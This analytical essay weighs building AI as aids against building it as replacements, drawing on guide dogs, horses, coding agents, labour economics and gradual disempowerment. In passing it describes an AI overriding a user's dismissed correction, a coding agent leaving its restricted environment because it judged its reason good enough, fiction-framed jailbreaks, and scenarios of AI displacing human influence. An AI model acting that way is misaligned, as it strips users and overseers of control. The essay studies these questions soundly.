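# Should AI Be Built to Assist People or to Replace Them?

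## What the choice between aids and replacements means

Since about 1960, researchers have disagreed over what artificial intelligence (AI) is for. Some think they should mainly build systems that extend what a person can do, as a guide dog or a horse does. Others want to build general-purpose systems that could do most human work on their own. The choice could affect who keeps a job and, in the extreme case, whether people continue to run their own affairs.

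In one hypothetical hospital, a doctor examines a patient with chest pain, forms a view, and then consults an AI system that lists conditions she may have missed. She decides on the treatment and is accountable if she is wrong. In a second hospital, the patient describes the pain to an AI system that orders and reads the tests, diagnoses the disease and prescribes the drug without a doctor's involvement.

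The system that the doctor consults is an *aid*, which developers built to help a person do something that the person still directs and is responsible for. The system across town is a *replacement*, which developers built to do a person's work, or fill a person's role, without that person. *Augmentation* and *automation* describe how a machine is used, whatever its developers intended. Augmentation leaves a task with a person and makes the person better at it, while automation takes the task over. For example, if the doctor is tired and signs whatever tops the list, the system is automating her task even though developers built it as an aid.

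The prescribing system is also an *AI agent*: it pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little human input. Neither system needs to know anything outside medicine. *General-purpose AI* is a single system that can perform a wide range of tasks in many fields. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, uses wording close to this. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary in ways that matter.

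Two more terms describe possible outcomes. A person becomes *obsolete* when others no longer need them for the work and decisions that their income and influence depend on. A *successor* is an AI, or a population of AIs, that takes over from humanity as the main holder of ability and influence. The prescribing system could make some doctors obsolete, but it could not be a successor, because a successor would need more ability and influence than people in most of what people do, including government and research.

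### Three questions that the debate merges

People who argue about "replacement" may be asking how independently a system acts, whether it takes over paid work, or whether it could take humanity's place. The answers can differ sharply for the same machine.

In an essay for The Conversation, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recounts the October 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max. A sensor failed, the plane's newly designed automatic controls steered it downwards, and the pilots could not work out how to override them. For those minutes the system acted almost entirely on its own, but it had not replaced the pilots, and it could do nothing except move an aircraft.

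An airline check-in kiosk does nothing until a passenger presses a button, and Shneiderman praises it for the control it gives the user. It also does work that airlines used to pay a clerk to do. Because the same machine can help one person and replace another, anyone who calls a machine an aid should specify whom it helps.

No existing system has taken humanity's place, so any example must be hypothetical. Suppose ministers, judges and company boards keep their posts and salaries but come to approve whatever their AI systems recommend, because the recommendations are nearly always better than their own ideas. Each system gives advice only when someone requests it. Nobody has lost a job, but most of the ability, and in practice most of the influence, has moved to the machines.

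These cases should be kept apart because their remedies have little in common. A better override might have saved the aircraft but would not help the clerk. Retraining might help the clerk but not the ministers, who already have jobs. Bengio and colleagues make similar distinctions. They classify loss of control as a kind of malfunction, and cover labour markets and human autonomy in separate chapters under risks to society at large. An argument that succeeds on one question does not settle the others. Proof that diagnostic software will put doctors out of work, for example, would not show anything about the future of the species.

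### Where the aim of building aids comes from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist Licklider gave an early and influential statement of the aim of building aids. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He expected people to set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Computers would also do some diagnosis (broadly, recognising patterns), but there he gave them a "clearly secondary status".

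For evidence, Licklider tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. Once, to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours putting the numbers into comparable form and then a few seconds reading off the answer. He admitted that one man's observations of himself are weak evidence, but they suggested that a machine would help most with the preparation.

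He wrote that a person's presence does not make a system a partnership. In some large military and industrial systems, engineers had tried to automate everything and fallen short, and the people who remained were there "more to help than to be helped". If the hospital across town hired one doctor to read the scans its system could not, she would be in that position.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not be able to do much military problem-solving on their own before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he said it might be 10 or 500. People who now want the field to aim permanently at building aids are therefore asking for more than he did.

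*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) proposed a research programme to raise a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI in California, treated a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods as a single system to be improved, so a faster computer would help little if nobody had learned to work with it.

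Engelbart's example was an architect working at a screen about three feet across, with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect sketches a building into a hillside, and the clerk redraws the view and looks up information in handbooks. It calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart also proposed starting with the work of computer programmers, so that each gain in their effectiveness would help them produce the next one. Technology would then speed up its own development, with people involved at every step.

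Shneiderman applied this tradition to the design of everyday products, calling the approach human-centred AI. In The Conversation he points to navigation apps that show alternative routes and leave the choice to the driver, and to cameras that handle the focus while the photographer composes the picture. He argues first that machines superior to people are a fantasy and that success lies in modest tools. That argument looks weaker now that at least 700 million people use leading general-purpose systems every week, by the count of Bengio and colleagues. His second argument is that developers who assume a machine will work tend to provide too few of the controls a person needs when it fails, and this safety concern applies to powerful machines as well as weak ones.

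People who favour assistance disagree about how close the partnership should be. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, accepts the view of AI as a tool but not as a competitor or a collaborator. She argues that collaboration needs parties with comparable intentions and responsibility, which a machine lacks, and she counts Licklider's symbiosis among the mistaken views. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, want something like a colleague, a system that differs from people, makes up for their weaknesses, and asks for help when needed. They allow that people might end up working with the AIs, and not only the AIs with people. The word "aid" fits that arrangement less well, because an aid needs a person who directs the work and answers for it.

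### From imitating a person to AGI

People usually trace the other aim to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed an imitation game in 1950. A questioner exchanges written messages with a machine and a person, and tries to tell which is which. Dietrich and colleagues trace the idea through the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented in 1961 as a program that simulates human thought, to Nils Nilsson, who in 2006 described the field's goal as machines able to do every job people do for pay. They write as critics and doubt that Turing meant his game as a strict test of intelligence, but the aims they list are ones the researchers themselves announced.

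Nilsson judged machines by whether they could do paid work instead of whether they could imitate human conversation. A machine might imitate a doctor's conversation perfectly and still be very bad at diagnosis, but to do a doctor's job it has to get the diagnosis right.

OpenAI built a similar standard into its charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires both autonomy and outperforming humans at most paid work, but leaves open whether such systems would take humanity's place. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or jobs. A machine that only gave advice could meet that description. This looser wording leaves much more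 room for a very capable aid than the charter's does, which is one reason some later writers break AGI into separate properties.

### What "primarily" does in the question

Almost nobody would argue for building only aids or only replacements. Shneiderman counts lifts and washing machines among the successes of automation. Even the best aid automates some work, and sometimes that work was another person's job. Licklider's partnership between people and computers depends on automating the clerical part of thinking. Some of the hours he logged in 1957 went into telling an assistant how to plot graphs, and his computer was meant to take over that assistant's work.

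Builders of general AI systems say they favor assisting people. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wants to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible so that people can pursue their own goals. About six weeks later, he and the company's chief scientist went further. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), calling such a future unfulfilling and dangerous. In the same plan, the first of OpenAI's three main goals is to build an automated AI researcher. They expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research in tandem with its staff.

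These positions are compatible if people keep choosing the goals while machines do most of the work. A doctor, for example, would decide what a good outcome is for her patient, and a system would make the diagnosis. People disagree about whether that arrangement can last, and a company's statement of intent does little to settle the question.

The word "primarily" makes this a question about priorities, meaning which aim gets the money and the best researchers, and which gives way when the two conflict. They conflict, for example, when a developer has one year's budget to improve the hospital software. The team can spend it on showing the doctor why the system suspects a particular disease, so that she catches more of its errors, or on pushing the error rate so low that no doctor needs to look. Both are improvements, but the second makes the first pointless. An advocate of aids can welcome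 a good deal of automation and still say that the team should choose the explanations.

### What general-purpose agents can do in late 2026

By November 2026 agents could do a good deal of skilled work while a person mainly supervised. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model could complete tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours, with a 50% success rate, in a test by the independent evaluation group METR. This was near the limit of what METR could measure, but at that success rate someone must still check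 the result. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* examined how much of the company's own research AI performs. By the company's own measurement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while Claude does most of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company does not claim Claude can build its successor alone. The 26% figure rests on internal records such as Slack messages, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Outsiders have little to check the figure against. METR's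 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

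## The proposal to build aids, and what guide dogs and horses show

AI agents such as Claude are getting better at work that people already do. Proponents of building aids want researchers to focus instead on abilities that people lack, and to let people choose the goals. Working animals are a precedent for this approach. Dogs smell things that people cannot and horses outrun any rider, yet after thousands of years of working with people, neither has come close to replacing us.

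The precedent holds even when the helper is much better than the person at some tasks. A dog's nose is far better than its owner's, and the partnership works because the owner is better at nearly everything else, including deciding what to look for. Similarly, a system that far outperformed doctors at spotting tumours on scans would still be an aid if a doctor decided what to do about each tumour. This is a stronger case than Shneiderman's argument for modest tools, because it could still hold if machines beat people in many separate fields.

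In The Conversation, Shneiderman himself compared researchers who try to build independent, humanlike machines to alchemists, whose backers could have spent their money better.

In her book *The New Breed* (2021), Kate Darling, a research specialist at MIT's Media Lab, compares robots with animals, which have long worked alongside people. She told Science Friday that people compare robots with humans without noticing, and that this habit produces stories in which robots rise up or replace us. The animal comparison removes the assumption that a better machine must be more humanlike, but it cannot guarantee that developers will stop at something like an animal.

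### How a guide dog team works

Suppose a blind woman is walking with her guide dog to a pharmacy a few streets away. She says "forward", and the dog leads her in a straight line, going around a bin or another pedestrian, until it stops at a kerb. According to BC & Alberta Guide Dogs' *Guide Dogs & Navigation*, changes of direction always come from the handler, so she chooses whether to turn or go on. Dogs remember familiar routes, but she is still responsible for knowing the way.

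A guide dog's handler follows the dog's movements through her hand. *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022), for which engineers watched handlers at work before designing a machine, reports that most handlers walk with a rigid-handled harness because a soft leash makes the dog's motion hard to interpret. The handler walks beside the dog's hindquarters, so that when it stops at a kerb she can find the edge with her foot in a single step.

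A guide dog does not read traffic lights, so its handler listens to the traffic and judges when to cross. In a British study cited by Better Health Channel, an Australian government health site, 92 per cent of respondents believed that the dog decides. If the handler misjudges and says "forward" as a car approaches, the dog stays where it is. Guide dogs are trained to refuse commands that would put their handlers in danger, which trainers call *intelligent disobedience*. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, from the American school The Seeing Eye, gives another example, in which a dog refuses a command to step off a subway platform when no train is there. Morris Frank, who co-founded the school, showed New Yorkers in 1928 how his dog Buddy could take him across a dangerous street.

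### Who is in charge

According to Communications of the ACM, the charity Guide Dogs UK describes the dog as the pilot and the handler as the navigator. The handler chooses where to go, and the dog gets them both there safely.

The dog can block the woman's step, but it cannot decide that they should go to the park instead. It makes sense to give the dog this veto even though it is sometimes mistaken, because a wrong refusal delays her only a few seconds at the kerb, while wrongly obeying her could get her killed.

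*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes five steps a machine would need to take to do the same. At the kerb, a guide robot would start with the standing goal of keeping the woman safe. It would receive her command, "forward", and infer that she plans to cross here and now. Then it would check that plan against its goal and find that the two conflict because a car is approaching. Finally, it would choose a response, such as stopping, asking her a question or proposing another place to cross.

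Mirsky, a computer scientist, uses the guide dog to argue for machines with more independence. She thinks strict obedience limits what a machine can contribute to a team, and she wants AI systems to stop being passive tools. Her guide robot would detect when a safe turn leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage, and would suggest a different route in time. That would be useful, although the robot would take over some of the handler's navigation.

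Some of her other examples go much further than a dog does. In one, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. This is hard to reconcile with her own rule that the user has the last word at such a low level of autonomy. A dog does sometimes pull its handler away from an obstacle, which Mirsky counts as briefly taking control of their path. But the handler feels the pull as it happens, whereas a lawyer might sign the document without learning that the software had changed it.

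*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the problem as a mathematical game in which a leader gives commands and a better-informed follower decides how to respond. The follower's best strategy is to refuse harmful commands, which prevents harm even when no safe path to the goal exists. The result supports the idea that a helper can protect someone without having final control. Real streets are harder than the model, however. The paper notes that the safe and harmful actions around a real guide dog change over time, and that AI systems make mistakes in practice.

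Guide dog owners describe a less clear division of roles than that between pilot and navigator. Suvi Satama of the University of Turku and Astrid Huopalainen of Aalto University studied 13 assistance dogs and their owners through interviews, observation and photographs, and published the results in the journal *Human Relations*. Some of the dogs guide blind people, while others do work such as detecting changes in a diabetic owner's blood sugar. The University of Turku's *Assistance dogs interpret needs of the person they assist non-verbally* (2026) reports that owners sometimes have to rely on the dog's judgement more than on their own. Popular Science's *Robots can’t replace guide dogs* quotes one participant who got a guide dog after going blind: "I had to relinquish control and trust the dog". Another participant found it hard to say where the person ended and the dog began.

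Interviews about 13 dogs cannot establish how often owners defer, or whether they are safer when they do. They do suggest that a person can keep every formal decision and still depend on a helper for facts she cannot perceive. The diabetic owner is in a better position than most because she can test her blood when the dog signals a change, though she still relies on the dog to know when to test. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system may have no similarly quick way to check it.

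### Horse and rider

A horse supplies speed and strength while its rider does most of the planning. In *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024) trace this division of labor to evolution. Horses are prey animals, which see clearly along the horizon and run when something frightens them. People have a predator's depth perception and can make and revise plans. A wild horse might hop over a stream, but a trained horse with a rider can jump 27 feet.

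Jarrahi and Ahalt, of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, use this pairing as a model for all AI. They want developers to build systems whose strengths make up for human weaknesses, instead of trying to mimic human thinking. Riders trust a horse when they can predict it, so the researchers ask for AI systems that behave consistently and whose decisions people can understand. They found ChatGPT and similar general-purpose systems opaque and inconsistent. As a partial remedy, they suggest that developers focus more on models trained on good data from a single field.

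Jarrahi and Ahalt also hold that the responsibility is unequal. A rider can let the horse make some decisions but still answers for where the two end up. This closely matches the definition of an aid. The paper's evidence, though, is the analogy and a few examples, such as software that marks suspicious areas on scans for radiologists. Jarrahi and Ahalt assume, without testing it, that a person and an AI system together outperform either one alone.

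About 20 years earlier, engineers had used the horse to think about a practical problem in cockpits. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, a NASA memorandum, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) observed that automation had reduced pilots' physical work but left many of them asking what the aircraft was doing. In some planes the control stick was a simple spring-loaded lever, so pilots could feel their own movements in it but not whether the aircraft's control surfaces were following.

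The engineers asked readers to picture a cyclist who is late for an appointment and crossing a crowded park. He has to stop to read his map. Then he sees a policeman on a horse moving easily through the same crowd while looking around and attending to other things. The horse avoids trees and people by itself, and the policeman can feel what it is doing through the saddle and the reins.

The H-metaphor applies this arrangement to vehicles. On a *tight rein*, the rider controls the horse closely, as in dressage. On a *loose rein*, the horse has more freedom while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle, and the rider can tighten the rein when necessary. Flemisch and colleagues thought these might be the ends of a continuous range. In a car or aircraft, a motorised joystick would push back against the driver's hand, so the driver could feel where the vehicle was heading and take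 over by gripping more firmly. If the vehicle could not find a clear path, it would proceed more cautiously, and if the driver lost consciousness, it would manoeuvre to a safe state.

This settles what should happen when circumstances change halfway through a task, which a fixed division of labour leaves open. The person can adjust the machine's independence from moment to moment and can always feel how much it has. The Lion Air pilots had no such connection with the system that was steering their plane downwards.

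Flemisch and colleagues also concluded that, because horses have carried people safely over dangerous ground with fairly limited general intelligence, designers should concentrate on the situations that matter for a vehicle's safety and use "rather than pursuing abstract, human-like intelligence". This is the proposal to build aids, applied only to vehicles. The memorandum presents a design idea but does not test it. The engineers acknowledged that riding takes substantial training and that even a routine ride needs vigilance, and they thought it premature to expect a machine as capable as a horse.

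### Dennett's case for machines without drives

Dogs and horses want things such as food and company, and sometimes they want to run away. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to think a machine could be just as useful without wanting anything. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) credited the AI breakthroughs of the time largely to engineers who had turned away from human thought and used computing power to find patterns in data. These systems did not understand what they were doing, and he thought they gained their power by leaving out "the overhead of a human mind", with its worries, distractions and allegiances.

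If competence does not need drives, we can build a tool to do a colleague's work without giving it wishes that might conflict with ours. In the same collection of essays, the psychologist Gary Klein thought instead that AI could grow into a collaborator, and that people would have the same give and take with it as with a favourite colleague (*Domination Versus Domestication*, 2015).

A guide dog that refuses a command seems closer to Klein's collaborator than to Dennett's tool, because give and take includes disagreement. But a machine can refuse a command without caring about anyone. Engineers can build automatic emergency braking that stops a car even when the driver's foot is on the accelerator.

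Dennett thought people could safely hand over the drudgery of thinking to machines as long as they kept up their own skills and did not overestimate the machines' understanding. His medical example suggests that staying in charge would be hard even then. Once a diagnostic system outperforms human experts, he wrote, people will have a moral obligation to use its results, and a doctor who defies it will be asking for a malpractice suit. The doctor would still sign the prescription but would no longer be free to disagree. Even a machine with no ambitions could then have as much influence as the systems whose advice the ministers always approve.

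Dennett had in mind systems such as IBM's Watson. An AI agent that works towards a goal for hours behaves in some respects as if it had drives, whether or not it has any, and some researchers think that tools tend to become agents. Dennett's argument is a reason not to add drives deliberately, but something similar might still appear when developers train a system to finish long tasks.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

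Dogs cannot plan journeys, so handlers have never had to protect their authority over the route. Thousands of years of safe partnership with dogs are therefore good evidence about helpers with that limitation, but only weak evidence about more capable ones. AI developers would have to maintain the limitation deliberately.

Robot guide dogs already test this. Popular Science points out that a robot with satellite navigation could take its user to a typed destination, much as a taxi app does. The user would still decide where to go, but the robot would choose the streets as well as the way around obstacles. Many blind people might welcome that with good reason, since an aid exists to give its user more freedom. But the robot would take over the choice of streets, which the person makes in every guide dog team today.

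A dog is also an agent with interests of its own. At a meeting of people with visual impairments, Satama watched an assistance dog crawl away towards another dog and some interesting smells when it was supposed to stay on the floor. Its owner didn't notice. Horses are more assertive. According to Flemisch and colleagues, they judge a rider's place in the social order and may challenge it. This matters most in dangerous situations, when a horse may not follow a rider it ranks below itself. Handlers and riders cope because these animals want modest and familiar things.

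People owe working animals something in return. Aalto University's account of the same study quotes Huopalainen saying that their health and well-being must be a top priority, and the title of the *Human Relations* article quotes someone who feels bad that "I can't even throw him the ball". This complicates the comparison with AI. If an AI aid has no interests, the mutual trust between an assistance dog and its user has no real counterpart, and people should trust the aid only as far as its record justifies. If it does have interests, people may have duties towards it, and its wishes could be harder to satisfy than a dog's.

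Breeders also had plenty of time. Faunalytics' *Let Me Lead* explains that guide dog organisations breed most of their own dogs and assess them for traits such as trainability and low aggression. Although these organisations often have decades of experience, most of the puppies still fail and go on to other service work or become companions. The process is slow and wasteful, but trainers can see a dog's faults before anyone's life depends on it, and a fault they miss endangers only one dog and its handler.

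AI developers can change far more from one version to the next than breeders can from one generation to the next, and a fault they miss recurs in every copy of the system. Unlike breeders, though, they can run the same test on a system thousands of times and go back to an earlier version. How far this makes up for the faster change depends on whether the system behaves in use as it did in the test. Trainers can judge this better for an animal, because people have known its species for thousands of years.

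Finally, an aid can be useful and still be replaced. Training a service dog costs upwards of $50,000, according to Popular Science, so engineers have good reason to look for a substitute. *See Spot Guide* (2024) compared a guide dog's skills with those of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The robot could lead a person in a straight line and avoid obstacles, but the researchers listed intelligent disobedience only as "possible". Researchers at Binghamton University have since built a robot guide dog that talks with its user, and participants in their study were enthusiastic. According to Popular Science, the dog is still the better choice by far, because it reads its owner's gestures and moods in ways that a robot cannot.

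Horses were themselves replaced, and their numbers fell by more than 80 per cent from a peak around 1910, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Comparing AI to a working animal treats people as the riders, but an employee whose firm is choosing between staff and software may be closer to the position of the horse.

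### A coding agent in the dog's position

A *coding agent* is an AI agent that writes and changes software. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks one to make the checkout page load faster. She has set the goal, as a guide dog's handler chooses the destination. The agent finds the slow part of the code, rewrites it and runs the shop's tests, working around a missing file as a dog works around a bin. Later she tells it to delete an old folder to free disk space. The folder holds the only copy of last year's orders, so the agent stops and shows them to her. Checking takes her a minute, even if the orders turn out to be worthless, whereas the shop might have lost its records if the agent had obeyed. So far, the division of authority between handler and guide dog fits coding agents well.

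The guide dog comparison fits less well between the command and the result. A handler chooses every turn, but the agent finds its own way through the code. The programmer has nothing like a harness and may see only the outcome, as several hundred changed lines. The company could require the agent to stop and ask at certain points, as a guide dog stops at kerbs, for instance before it installs new software or touches the live shop. But someone would have to decide in advance which points in the software are dangerous, whereas a street's kerbs are already there. And if the agent stops 50 times a day, the programmer may start approving requests without reading them, like the tired doctor who signs whatever is at the top of the list.

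Stopping is not always safe for an AI agent, either. A guide dog that stops at a kerb keeps its handler out of traffic, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a shop's customer records between databases may leave both sets incomplete.

A guide dog needs a handler who can hear the traffic and knows the way to the pharmacy. A programmer may understand the code less well than the agent does, but she knows other things, such as what the shop has promised its customers and which risks its owners would accept. Her authority makes most sense over decisions that depend on such knowledge. Agents still make enough mistakes that someone has to check the code too, but she will have less checking to do if they become more reliable.

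Giving machines more freedom to disobey would be riskier in software than on a street. Mirsky imagines a warehouse robot, confined to a fenced site, that breaks through the fence to carry explosives away from a fire. A coding agent would be doing the equivalent if it left the restricted environment in which the company runs it because it judged its reason good enough. Mirsky wants researchers to start instead with cases in which the machine and its human teammates share all their goals, to define clearly where a machine may act alone, and to leave ultimate control with human designers.

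She also points out that people already get language models past their safeguards by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and that someone could exploit an AI's ability to disobey in a similar way. A guide dog would be hard to fool about an oncoming car, but a coding agent works largely from text, so anyone who can give it text can invent an emergency. The company could reduce that risk by letting the agent refuse or stop on its own judgement while requiring a person's permission for anything beyond its instructions. However, the agent might then find a serious fault on a Friday night and leave it unrepaired until Monday because nobody was there to approve the repair.

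## The argument that building a successor makes people obsolete

Waiting for a person's permission could cost the online shop a weekend. Suppose a rival shop lets its agent repair faults alone and has its site working again by midnight on Friday. If customers move to the rival, the first shop's owners have a reason to drop their rule, and then to wonder what they pay the programmer for. Some people think that this kind of pressure, acting on a whole economy, would end with AI taking humanity's place. Their argument has five premises:

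1. AI can come to do nearly everything that people do, and do it better or more cheaply.
2. Competition will lead firms and states to use AI in place of people.
3. People's income and political influence rest largely on the fact that others need them.
4. People would therefore lose both.
5. That loss would be bad even if the machines were benign.

Strictly speaking, premise 4 is a conclusion, and it follows only if nothing else protects people whom nobody needs. The argument does not require a machine that hates people or seizes power overnight.

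### Butler, Wiener and Joy

The English writer Samuel Butler made this argument in 1863 in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He wrote that machines were improving far faster than any animal had evolved, and that the people improving them were creating their own successors. He expected people to become to machines what dogs and horses are to people. They would probably live better that way than in the wild, he thought, because the machines would still need people to look after them. Butler then called for a war to the death against every machine, though the letter is partly a joke.

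Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied the argument to wages. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he predicted that once machines could make routine decisions, a person of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that was worth buying. Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he compared the automatic machine to slave labour and warned that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions.

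Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried that people would become dependent on machines. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in the magazine *Wired* in 2000, quotes a passage in which people hand one decision after another to machines, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy had admired the passage before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy concluded that researchers should give up some lines of work, including some in robotics.

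### What happened to working horses

*Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, by the economist Wassily Leontief (1979), uses telephone exchanges as an example of how machines displace workers. Connecting a million long-distance calls once took several thousand operators, then several hundred, and by the time he wrote, a few dozen. Output per operator rose as the number of operators fell, and would become infinite when the company dismissed the last one.

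He also used horses to show that rising output per worker does not prove that employers will keep needing workers. Suppose a farm brings in 1,000 sacks of grain a year with ten horses, then buys a tractor and brings in the same amount with two. The harvest per horse has risen from 100 sacks to 500, even though the tractor is replacing the horses.

In a later passage, reprinted on the website Fabius Maximus (2015), Leontief wrote that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Economists often assured such workers that they would find jobs in another industry. He thought this was no more certain than horses finding some other productive use after losing their work in transport and farming.

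Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (2015) recount in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced the stagecoach. A horse's job would have looked safe for most of the nineteenth century. Then cars and tractors spread, and by 1960 only three million horses were left.

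The horse population fell over decades, and for much of that time the decline was easy to miss. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5 per cent had a tractor and no horses or mules. A farmer then could reasonably have expected horses to keep a large role. Ten years later the horse population was 70 per cent below its peak.

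The example of horses shows that an economy can grow while one kind of worker drops out of it. In *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo give one reason to doubt that people are that kind of worker. As machines take over old tasks, employers create new and more complex ones, and people have been better suited to these than machines were. Horses had no such new tasks to move into. This account describes the past two centuries well, but new tasks would stop protecting people if AI could learn each one as soon as a person could, as the obsolescence argument supposes.

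Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people sometimes want to deal with other people. Regulars go to a bar partly for the welcome, and a good coach supplies motivation that no exercise video can. Such jobs could survive even if machines did everything else better, though they seem unlikely to support a whole workforce. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also doubted that machines could replace human labour within a decade, partly because people were better at setting goals and working out how to reach them. That decade has passed and people still hold most jobs, but AI agents can now work out how to reach many goals.

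Forecasts of obsolescence have a poor record too. In a 1982 essay, Leontief worried that American unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next, but by the end of the century it was much lower than when he wrote. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) looks back at the essay and concludes that he sometimes identified the main issues and sometimes missed them.

### What a person could earn beside a cheaper machine

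Economists have another reply, which holds even if people are worse than machines at everything. By the principle of *comparative advantage*, two parties can gain from trade even when one of them does every job better, because the time that party spends on one job is unavailable for others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she can spend that time operating.

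Suppose an AI system needs half an hour on a certain computer to do what a bookkeeper does in an hour, and anyone can rent that computer for $4 an hour. The AI then does an hour of her work for $2, so no employer will pay her more than about $2 for it. She can still find work at that wage, so trade continues, as the principle predicts. But a 40-hour week would earn her $80, which is not a living wage in any rich country.

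Now suppose that computing is scarce, and drug companies will pay 50 dollars an hour for the same computers. Her task needs half an hour of machine time, which could earn 25 dollars elsewhere, so an employer saves money by paying her anything less than that. Neither she nor the AI has become better or worse at bookkeeping, but the most she can earn has risen from 2 dollars to 25 because the computers now have a more valuable use.

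The outcome depends on whether computing stays scarce. If supplying one more computer costs 4 dollars an hour and customers pay 50, companies will build more of them until the price falls towards 4 dollars and the bookkeeper's maximum wage falls towards 2. Only a lasting limit, for instance on chips or electricity, would keep her maximum wage near 25. But a limit on electricity could also hurt her, because she would have to bid against data centres for the electricity she uses.

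These sums leave out the cost of employing someone. If checking the bookkeeper's work and correcting her mistakes costs 3 dollars an hour more than doing the same for the AI, her maximum wage drops to 22 dollars when computing is scarce. When computing is cheap, her job disappears, because the employer would lose money even if she worked for nothing. Something similar happened to horses, which could still pull a cart in 1950, but on many farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and care.

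Comparative advantage is therefore a good answer to the claim that people would have nothing useful left to do, but it does not guarantee that work would pay enough to live on.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) explain why people who lose their wages might later lose their say in how their country is run. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because none of them could work without people. Firms need staff, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the public has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

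In a country that raises most of its tax from wages, the treasury loses money when workers fall ill or strike, so ministers have a selfish reason to listen to them. If AI systems came to do most of the work, and taxes on AI companies' profits replaced taxes on wages, the treasury would lose almost nothing from a strike but a great deal from the departure of one large AI company. The companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying for looser rules, and their systems would produce much of what voters read and watch. Looser rules would let firms replace more people, which would raise profits again.

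Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country with a *rentier state*, which lives on income from oil or minerals and so depends less on its citizens' taxes and consent. Some oil states treat their people badly, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. The comparison suggests that a government's sources of income affect its conduct, but that sound institutions can withstand the effect if they are in place before the income arrives.

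This could happen without anyone planning it and without sudden leaps in AI. A manager who keeps people in their jobs loses business to one who does not, and a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who lets machines decide. Kulveit and colleagues think that people's loss of influence could become permanent and could even lead to human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a large share of the world's resources, which would then have other uses.

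Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people barely react in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. In his reading, they include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and they largely set aside revolt by assuming that AI would strengthen the security forces. He argues that people have often organised against new machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained and went on strike for protection against AI in 2023. He expects skilled professionals to organise more effectively than the textile workers did. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy would alter how AI spreads.

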